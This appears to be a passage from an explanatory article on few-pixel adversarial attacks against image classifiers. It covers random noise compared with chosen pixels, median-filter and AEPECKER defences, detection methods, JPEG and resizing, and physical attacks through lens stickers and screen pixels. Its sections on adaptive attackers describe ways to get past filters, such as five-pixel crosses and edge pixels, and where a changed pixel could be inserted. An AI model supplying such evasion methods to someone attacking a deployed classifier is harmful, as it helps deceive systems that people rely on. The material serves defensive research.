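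For 100 ImageNet pictures, the average noise density needed to change the service's labels was 14.25%, and 35% was always enough. With 10% noise, a teapot was labelled "biology", and with 20%, an airplane was labelled "bird". For 40 pictures of faces, an average of 23.8% stopped the service from detecting the face. People could still easily recognise the objects and faces. When Hosseini and colleagues filtered the noise from the pictures before submitting them, the service returned mostly the original labels.

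These densities refer to channel values, not pixels. If each channel has a probability p of being forced to 0 or 255, a pixel stays unchanged with probability (1 − p)³, so noise alters about 37% of pixels at p = 14.25% and about 73% at 35%. Hosseini and colleagues required every label to be wrong, so less noise might have been enough to change only the top label. The steps of 5 points also push the average up. The result describes the service as it was in April 2017, and later models may need more noise.

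ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of corrupted ImageNet pictures, also includes this kind of noise. The mildest setting of the noise affects 3% of the channel values, or about 9% of the pixels. Scores on ImageNet-C therefore measure how well a classifier handles noise across the whole picture, and are weak evidence of how it handles a few isolated dots.

In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) changed only one to five random pixels in every test picture to black ("dead"), white ("hot") or a random colour ("stuck"), and repeated each test 25 times. Their network labelled 86.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and five white pixels lowered that accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Black pixels and random colours did less damage.

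MNIST digits were far more sensitive. Accuracy started at 97.4% and fell by about 45 points with five white pixels, about 30 points with five random grey pixels, and hardly at all with five black ones. The digits are white on a black background, so a black pixel usually changes nothing, while a white one looks like part of a digit. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had found fewer critical pixels on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because their test never turned a dark background pixel white.

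Training on faulty pictures largely solved the problem. After Cavey and colleagues trained a network on digits with seven white-pixel faults each, its accuracy stayed above 97% on digits with two random faults of any of the three types. This training protects against accidental faults, but an attacker would look for pixels that still fool the network.

These experiments simulate dots in an image more accurately than they simulate camera faults. Cavey and colleagues changed all three channels of a pixel in the finished 32×32 picture and did not simulate demosaicing or shrinking. They describe a dead pixel as one whose three sub-pixels stay unlit, which fits a screen rather than a camera sensor.

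### Camera failures in driving systems

Ceccarelli and Secci used larger pictures, simulating camera failures in street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset and running six object detectors on the results. An object detector draws a box around each car it finds. Its score, average precision, combines the share of cars it finds with the share of its boxes that are right.

The researchers blackened 1, 50, 200 or 500 random pixels in KITTI pictures, and in other tests drew one or three black lines across the picture, like those a readout fault leaves. The largest drop in score in any of these tests was from 88% to 84%, for one detector with 500 black pixels, which is roughly 0.11% of a picture of about 1,242×375 pixels. Other failures did far more harm. Removing the colour, for example, cut most detectors' scores to below 10%.

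Ceccarelli and Secci also injected failures into the camera of a simulated self-driving car. Over 150 trips, the car collided four times when its pictures were clean and five times when each picture had one black pixel in the corner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are unclear for 200 black pixels, which made up 0.33% of the car's much smaller pictures. Ceccarelli and Secci describe the driving software as robust to this failure in one passage, but in another they cite the collisions that occurred with it as evidence that failures with small visual effects can matter. The software had also been trained on pictures with missing pixels, so other systems might be less robust.

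All the simulated pixels were black, but hot pixels, which appear bright, are much more common in real cameras. The tests don't show whether 500 white pixels would have done more damage, as white pixels did on a smaller scale in Cavey and colleagues' work.

### Random pixels against chosen pixels

Whether an attacker chose the changed pixels matters far more than how many there are. The table compares results for random faults with results for the attacks described earlier. The networks, tasks and measures differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

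| Pictures | Pixels changed | Share of picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 random white pixels | 0.49% | Accuracy falls from 87% to about 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 chosen pixels | 0.49% | Accuracy falls from about 94% to 6% |
| KITTI street scenes | 500 random black pixels | 0.11% | Average precision falls from 88% to 84% at worst |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 chosen pixels | 0.10% | Accuracy falls to about 4% |
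| ImageNet, Google's service in 2017 | Random noise | 37% on average | No original label remains |

By these figures, random noise had to change several hundred times as much of the picture as an attack with deliberately chosen pixels. Hosseini and colleagues used a stricter test, which explains some of that gap, but on CIFAR-10 the contrast is just as stark when noise and attack change the same number of pixels.

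The linear account explains why. In the worked example, an attacker needs to change only the ten heavy pixels. Random faults mostly hit light ones, and half of them push the score away from the boundary, so their effects largely cancel out. Even if all 1,000 pixels turned black or white at random, the score would reach the boundary less than 0.2% of the time. Heavy noise on a real photograph also covers up edges and textures that the network relies on.

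A wrong label on a picture with a dot is useful evidence of an attack, which a viewer who looks only at the picture would miss. It isn't proof, because random dots also change labels now and then. On CIFAR-10, a random white pixel lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas an attacker will normally use only a pixel that changes the label. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 pictures with dots had been attacked. If an investigator repairs the dot and the classifier's label changes, the chance of an attack rises to about one in eleven, assuming that accidental dots change the label 1% of the time.

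## What filters, compression and real cameras do to changed pixels

Software can repair altered pixels in every picture before the classifier receives it, even if nobody suspects an attack. This is possible because the attack must change pixels by a large amount, and a pixel that differs sharply from all its neighbours is easy to find. The usual tool is the median filter, which photographers already use to remove salt-and-pepper noise.

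### How a median filter removes a dot

A 3×3 median filter takes each pixel together with its eight neighbours, sorts the nine values and replaces the pixel with the middle one. Suppose an attacker has set the central pixel of this grey area to 255:

| 100 | 102 | 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 255 | 99 |
| 103 | 100 | 97 |

The values in order are 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 255. The fifth is 100, so the dot disappears. It would also disappear if its value were 180 or 0, because only its place in the order matters.

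An averaging filter works much less well. The mean of the nine values is 117, which leaves the centre 17 levels too bright. Each of the eight neighbours rises by about as much, because its window also includes the dot. The change still adds up to 155 levels, now spread over nine pixels. A linear classifier that gives neighbouring pixels similar weights would respond almost as strongly as to the original dot.

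The median filter also erases lines one pixel wide and rounds off corners, even in pictures that haven't been attacked.

### How often filtering restores the label

In *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt (2023) attacked the same three network designs as Su and colleagues, using 1,000 pictures from the original CIFAR-10 test set. They tried two repairs on each successfully attacked picture, a 3×3 median filter and faint random noise added to the whole picture.

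| Network | Correct before the attack | Attack succeeded | Median filter restored the label | Noise restored the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 801 | 358 (45%) | 203 (57%) | 160 (45%) |
| NiN | 854 | 382 (45%) | 242 (63%) | 133 (35%) |
| VGG16 | 815 | 527 (65%) | 364 (69%) | 182 (35%) |

Arvidsson and colleagues call their attack slightly less successful than the original attack, but they compare it with the original's rates on the Kaggle pictures. Their own rates are well above the 23 to 35% that Su and colleagues reported for the original test set, so that range probably understates how many ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures are vulnerable to a one-pixel change.

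The filter removed the visible dot every time, yet 31 to 43% of the attacked pictures still got a wrong label. Arvidsson and colleagues attribute this to blurring. In a 32×32 picture, a 3×3 window can cover a whole eye or wheel. Pictures vulnerable to single-pixel attacks also tend to lie close to the boundary between two labels, where slight blurring may be enough to push them across it.

The noise left the dot in place but still restored more than a third of the labels. Many one-pixel attacks are evidently fragile, which fits the earlier finding that about two thirds of them fail when the change moves to a neighbouring pixel.

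Training the networks on rotated, shifted and zoomed copies of the pictures increased the share of labels that the filter could restore, to about 73% on all three networks. After this training and filtering, the attack still caused wrong labels for only 83 of the 841 pictures that AllConv had labelled correctly. Arvidsson and colleagues left out of that count the pictures that were labelled correctly after the attack but wrongly after filtering, although they saw such cases. They also did not measure accuracy on filtered clean pictures.

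*A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) reports that median filtering succeeded on 98% of pictures from a pixel attack, compared with 57 to 69% in the table. It succeeded on only 9% of pictures from DeepFool, which makes small changes across the whole picture. Differences in the pictures, the networks or the filter's window could explain the gap between the 98% and the table's figures. The 98% would also be higher than the true rate if it included pictures whose label the attack had never changed.

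Median filtering probably reduces accuracy on clean pictures less at higher resolution, where a 3×3 window covers less of each object. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest on ImageNet-style pictures in which one entrant found that median filtering did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures. The entrant suggested that ImageNet may already contain many median-filtered photographs.

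### Repairing only the suspicious pixels

A filter that changes fewer pixels should do less damage. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, built a system called AEPECKER that repairs only pixels with extreme values:

1. Rescale the picture so that its values run from 0 to 1.
2. In each colour channel, mark values below a low threshold α or above a high threshold β.
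3. Remove the mark from a high value if the pixel's other two channels are also above 0.7, because such pixels usually belong to the sky or another bright area.
4. Remove the marks from any large connected region, since an attack on few pixels mostly leaves small, isolated ones.
5. Fill in the remaining marked values from their surroundings, a technique known as inpainting.

For example, an attack might change a pixel from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). With β set to 0.8, AEPECKER marks the blue value and replaces only that value.

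Zuo and colleagues tested the repair on two white-box attacks, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. For each attack, they used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The table gives the share that regained the correct label.

| Repair | Carlini and Wagner | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Compression by singular value decomposition, best setting | 44.5% | 27.4% |
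| Median filter | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| AEPECKER, best thresholds for each attack | 87.3% | 96.1% |
| AEPECKER, same thresholds for both (α = 0.1, β = 0.8) | 86.2% | 91.2% |

The best results are slightly optimistic because they come from trying nine pairs of thresholds on the test pictures. The best pair for JSMA has α = 0, so AEPECKER marks no dark values. That suits JSMA, which only brightened pixels in this test, but the same pair restored just 76.0% of the pictures from the other attack. The last row is more relevant to a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

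The repair also changed the label of 4.4% of the clean pictures that the network had classified correctly, compared with 0.3% on MNIST.

AEPECKER's rule for bright areas also leaves pure white dots unchanged, even on a dark background, because they are high in all three channels, as sky is. White is one of the eight extreme colours that attackers use.

### Detecting an attack by comparing two copies

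A system can also use the filter to detect attacks. *Feature Squeezing* proposed giving the network both the original picture and a simplified copy, such as a median-filtered one. If the network's probabilities for the two versions differ by more than a threshold, the system flags the picture as an attack.

AEPECKER replaces that threshold with a Siamese network, a pair of networks with the same weights. One receives the picture and the other its repaired copy, and the system flags the picture if the distance D between their outputs is too large. During training, a clean picture and its copy add D²/2 to the error, while an attacked picture and its copy add max(0, m − D)²/2. Reducing the error therefore pulls the outputs for clean pairs together and pushes those for attacked pairs at least m apart.

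Zuo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. These detectors found 97.1% of the Carlini and Wagner pictures and 99.7% of the JSMA pictures, and wrongly flagged 5.5% and 0% of clean pictures, respectively. A single detector trained on both attacks found 98.4% and 99.5%, with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. Feature squeezing found 98.1% and 83.7%, with a false alarm rate of 4.9%.

A 2% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one picture in 100,000 has been attacked, as in the earlier example, the detector raises about 2,000 false alarms for every real attack.

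The detector worked just as well with a much weaker repair, which only stored each channel value with fewer bits. That repair leaves the dots in place, but the detector found more than 99% of the pictures from each attack. Zuo and colleagues credit the design of the Siamese network, but the network may have learned to recognise bright dots, since both copies contained them. In that case, it might miss fainter changes.

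### An attacker who knows the defence

All these detection rates apply to attackers who haven't planned for the defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same caveat about the successes of feature squeezing. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested an attacker who does plan for a median filter, by treating the filter as part of the network and attacking the two together. The attack worked against filters of several sizes on MNIST, up to 5×5, and against a 2×2 filter on CIFAR-10. The altered pictures were no more distorted than those made to fool an unfiltered network.

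That work measured distortion by L2 size, so it doesn't show how many extra pixels a few-pixel attacker would need. A 3×3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle of the nine values in its window, so if five of those values are the same, the result must be that value. An attacker can therefore change a pixel and the four pixels directly above, below, left and right of it to one colour. The central pixel keeps the new colour because its window contains all five. The windows around the other four pixels contain only four changed pixels each, so the filter can remove those and leave one changed pixel where the attacker wants it. Any one-pixel attack that works on the filtered picture thus becomes a five-pixel attack on the original, although a cross of five pixels is easier to see than a single dot.

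Changing one pixel can sometimes still change the output of a median filter. The filter's window around the corner of a dark object may contain four dark pixels and five light ones, so the median is light. If the attacker turns one of the light pixels black, the median becomes dark.

A changed pixel at the edge of the picture can also survive a median filter. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) recommends a 2×2 window for the filter, which nearly always worked best against Carlini/Wagner attacks. In the version it describes, the window at the top edge contains each top-row pixel twice, and the filter takes the larger of the two middle values. A white pixel in the top row therefore survives because it supplies two of the four values.

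Zuo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about AEPECKER. This attacker checks whether each altered picture still fools the network after inpainting, and restarts the search up to ten times if it doesn't. Only 7 of 100 attempts succeeded, whereas *Adversarial Example Defenses* had defeated feature squeezing every time with a similar method. But this attacker never steers the search towards changes that AEPECKER ignores, such as white dots. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks that include the detector in the quantity they optimise.

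An attacker might also evade AEPECKER by using lower amplitudes. In ordinary Carlini and Wagner attacks, about 90% of the changed pixels ended at extreme values. When Zuo and colleagues tried to keep that share below 80%, they succeeded in only 5% of cases, and they conclude that large amplitudes are hard to avoid. But Croce and Hein's hidden attack often succeeds with small changes to many more pixels, which suggests that large amplitudes can be avoided. Most of those small changes would not cross AEPECKER's thresholds. A median filter might work better against them because it removes isolated changes of any size, but this has not been tested.

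### Looking beyond pixel values

*Detection Mechanisms of One-Pixel Attack* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of using the network's behaviour to find the changed pixel in CIFAR-10 pictures known to have one. The first used gradients to pick the pixel with the most influence on the label, and was right 9.1% of the time. The second used differential evolution, much as the attack does, to produce a list of suspect pixels, which included the right one 30.1% of the time.

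Both rates are far better than a random guess among 1,024 pixels, but low for a dot that stands out. An attacker needs only a pixel that fools the classifier, which may not be the most influential one. Methods based on pixel values do much better. Arvidsson and colleagues cite one that replaces any pixel that differs too much from its neighbours and protects 90 to 92% of pictures with 1 to 15 changed pixels. The detector in *OPA2D* reached detection rates of up to 100%.

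*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whole batches of pictures instead of single ones. Its detector compares each batch with a set of clean pictures, using features, the numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. It measures how widely the features are spread and how much they vary when slight noise is added to each picture. To estimate how large a difference chance can produce, it repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and divides them again. It then sets its threshold to flag at most 5% of clean batches.

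On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged essentially every batch that the sPGD attack had altered, with limits of 10 to 100 changed pixels. Zhou and colleagues did not test one-pixel changes. The detector also flagged every batch of ten pictures in which each pixel value had changed by at most four levels, so it doesn't depend on conspicuous dots.

Clean pictures in a batch dilute the evidence of an attack. With the same small changes, the detector flagged only 35% of batches containing ten attacked pictures and 40 clean ones. When only 1 or 2% of the pictures were attacked, it had limited power even with batches of 1,000, so an attacker who alters one picture in a hundred would usually escape detection. An alarm also doesn't show which pictures were altered, and a harmless change in the supply of pictures can set it off.

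Attackers who knew the method and used small changes across the whole picture reduced detection to 82% for batches of ten but hardly affected it for batches of 20 or more. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat this test with few-pixel attacks.

### What shrinking does to a dot

A picture often goes through ordinary processing before it reaches a classifier, and this can weaken an attack even when nobody is trying to defend against it. For example, if an attacker changes one pixel by 150 levels in a 224×224 picture, and software shrinks the picture to 32×32 by averaging each 7×7 block, the change falls to 150/49, or about 3 levels. To keep the full effect, the attacker would have to change all 49 pixels in the block by the same amount.

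Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel from each block, so a randomly placed dot has a 1 in 49 chance of surviving at full strength. An attacker who knows which pixels the software copies can choose one of them. Changing that pixel in the large picture then has the same effect as changing one pixel in the small one.

Enlarging a picture makes a changed pixel harder to filter out. If software enlarges a 32×32 picture to 224×224 by copying pixels, the changed pixel becomes a 7×7 block, and a 3×3 median filter would remove only the block's four corners. A defender should therefore filter the picture before enlarging it.

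### What JPEG does to a dot

JPEG compression saves space by dividing the strength of each of a block's 64 wave patterns by a fixed step and rounding the result to the nearest whole number. This removes patterns weaker than half a step. The steps are larger at lower quality settings and for finer patterns.

A single changed pixel contributes to nearly all of the 64 patterns JPEG uses to encode each 8×8 block. If a grey pixel changes by 150 levels, its typical contribution to each pattern is about 19. If every pixel instead moves up or down at random by 2 levels, the typical contribution is only about 2. At quality 90, JPEG's standard rounding steps for brightness range from 2 to 24, so rounding removes most of the faint change but keeps most of the single-pixel change.

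A dot with a value of 250 on a flat grey area of 100 starts out 150 levels brighter than its background. If it sits near the middle of a block, JPEG compression with the standard steps leaves it still about 150 levels brighter at quality 90 and about 88 levels brighter at quality 50, with faint ripples around it. Colour information usually suffers more, because most JPEG files store it at lower resolution and with larger steps, so a dot that differs from its surroundings mainly in colour would fade faster.

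The published JPEG tests used small changes across the whole picture, and no one seems to have published a direct measurement for few-pixel attacks. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often undid such whole-picture attacks when the changes were small but failed as they grew larger, which fits the calculation above. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), even the lightest compression, quality 100, sharply reduced the success of DeepFool on CIFAR-10. Stronger compression helped further at first, but eventually added so many artefacts that the network's errors increased again. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that light compression often fails to stop the attack and that heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and it cites adversarial examples designed to survive JPEG.

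Zuo and colleagues state that JPEG is unsuitable against few-pixel attacks, but they didn't test it. Their closest test, shown in the table above, was compression by singular value decomposition, which approximates a picture with fewer numbers. It restored at most 44.5% of the labels, far fewer than the median filter.

### Dots on a camera lens

An attacker who can't edit the picture file might put the dot in front of the camera instead. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed small dots on transparent film and stuck the film over a lens. A lens focused on a distant scene can't also focus on its own surface, so each dot blocks some of the light across a wide area of the picture and appears as a blurry, translucent spot.

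Li and colleagues describe the result as a blend of the original value x and the dot's colour γ:

new value = (1 − a)·x + a·γ

The opacity, a, is highest at the centre of the spot and fades towards its edge. In one of their illustrations, the maximum opacity is 0.3 and the radius 40 pixels. A black dot would lower a pixel value of 200 to 140 at the centre and to about 178 at 40 pixels away. A circle of that radius covers about 5,000 pixels, or a tenth of a 224×224 picture.

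The sticker also has to work on every picture the camera takes, because the attacker can't move the dots between shots. Li and colleagues chose positions and colours for up to ten dots to make the classifier give objects of one class a particular wrong label. With a real sticker and five pairs of classes, this worked on about half of the video frames (they report both 49.6% and 52%). In a simulation on ImageNet, the dots reduced accuracy on street signs from 64% to 18%.

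### One lit pixel on a phone screen

In *Screen Perturbation*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2023) describe what they call a one-pixel perturbation, in which the pixel is on a phone's screen rather than in the photograph. Some phones have a front camera under a small translucent part of the screen. When an app lights one pixel there, the light spreads into the camera and adds a coloured haze to the photograph.

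In simulations with 500 pictures from a reduced version of ImageNet, one lit screen pixel lowered the average accuracy of six networks from 85% to 14%. Part of this drop came from the screen itself, which blurs the picture even when dark and lowered accuracy to 63% on its own. Deblurring software brought accuracy back to 85% with a dark screen but only to 18% with one pixel lit, so the lit pixel caused most of the drop. With three real phones and pictures of faces, one lit pixel lowered the accuracy of two face-recognition networks from about 95% to between 1% and 4%.

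Image-quality scores show that this is very different from changing one pixel in a file. Ye and colleagues measured a PSNR of 23.7 dB between photographs taken with and without the lit pixel, which corresponds to a typical change of about 17 levels in every value of the picture. Even the largest possible one-pixel change to a 32×32 picture gives a higher PSNR, 30.1 dB, meaning less overall change.

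In a user study, none of the 30 participants noticed the lit pixels while using the phones. When they looked at the photographs, however, their answers showed that they could see the change in pictures from two of the three phones. For the third, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, which is weak evidence that the change was invisible.

### Where an attacker could change exactly one pixel

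A camera mixes pixels at several stages. The lens spreads light, demosaicing combines readings from neighbouring sensor cells, and compression and shrinking combine larger areas. An attacker who wants to change exactly one pixel of the network's input normally has to act after all of these steps, or know precisely how the remaining ones work.

A single-pixel attack is easiest against a service that lets people upload their own pictures. The attacker can shrink a photograph to the network's input size, change one pixel and save the result in a lossless format such as PNG. If the service doesn't resize or filter the upload, the changed pixel reaches the network intact.

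Altering someone else's picture is harder, because the attacker needs write access to the stored file or control of a connection that carries it without protection against tampering. Ye and colleagues note that a phone app needs special access to modify stored photographs, whereas any Android app can choose what it draws on the screen. That makes the haze easier to produce than a true one-pixel change.

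If the system stores large photographs and shrinks them by averaging, access to the files isn't enough for a one-pixel attack. The attacker must change the image in the memory of the program that runs the classifier, after the image is shrunk and before it enters the network. An attacker with that much control could often replace the whole picture or overwrite the label. Changing a single pixel would make sense mainly if someone might later check the picture against the label.
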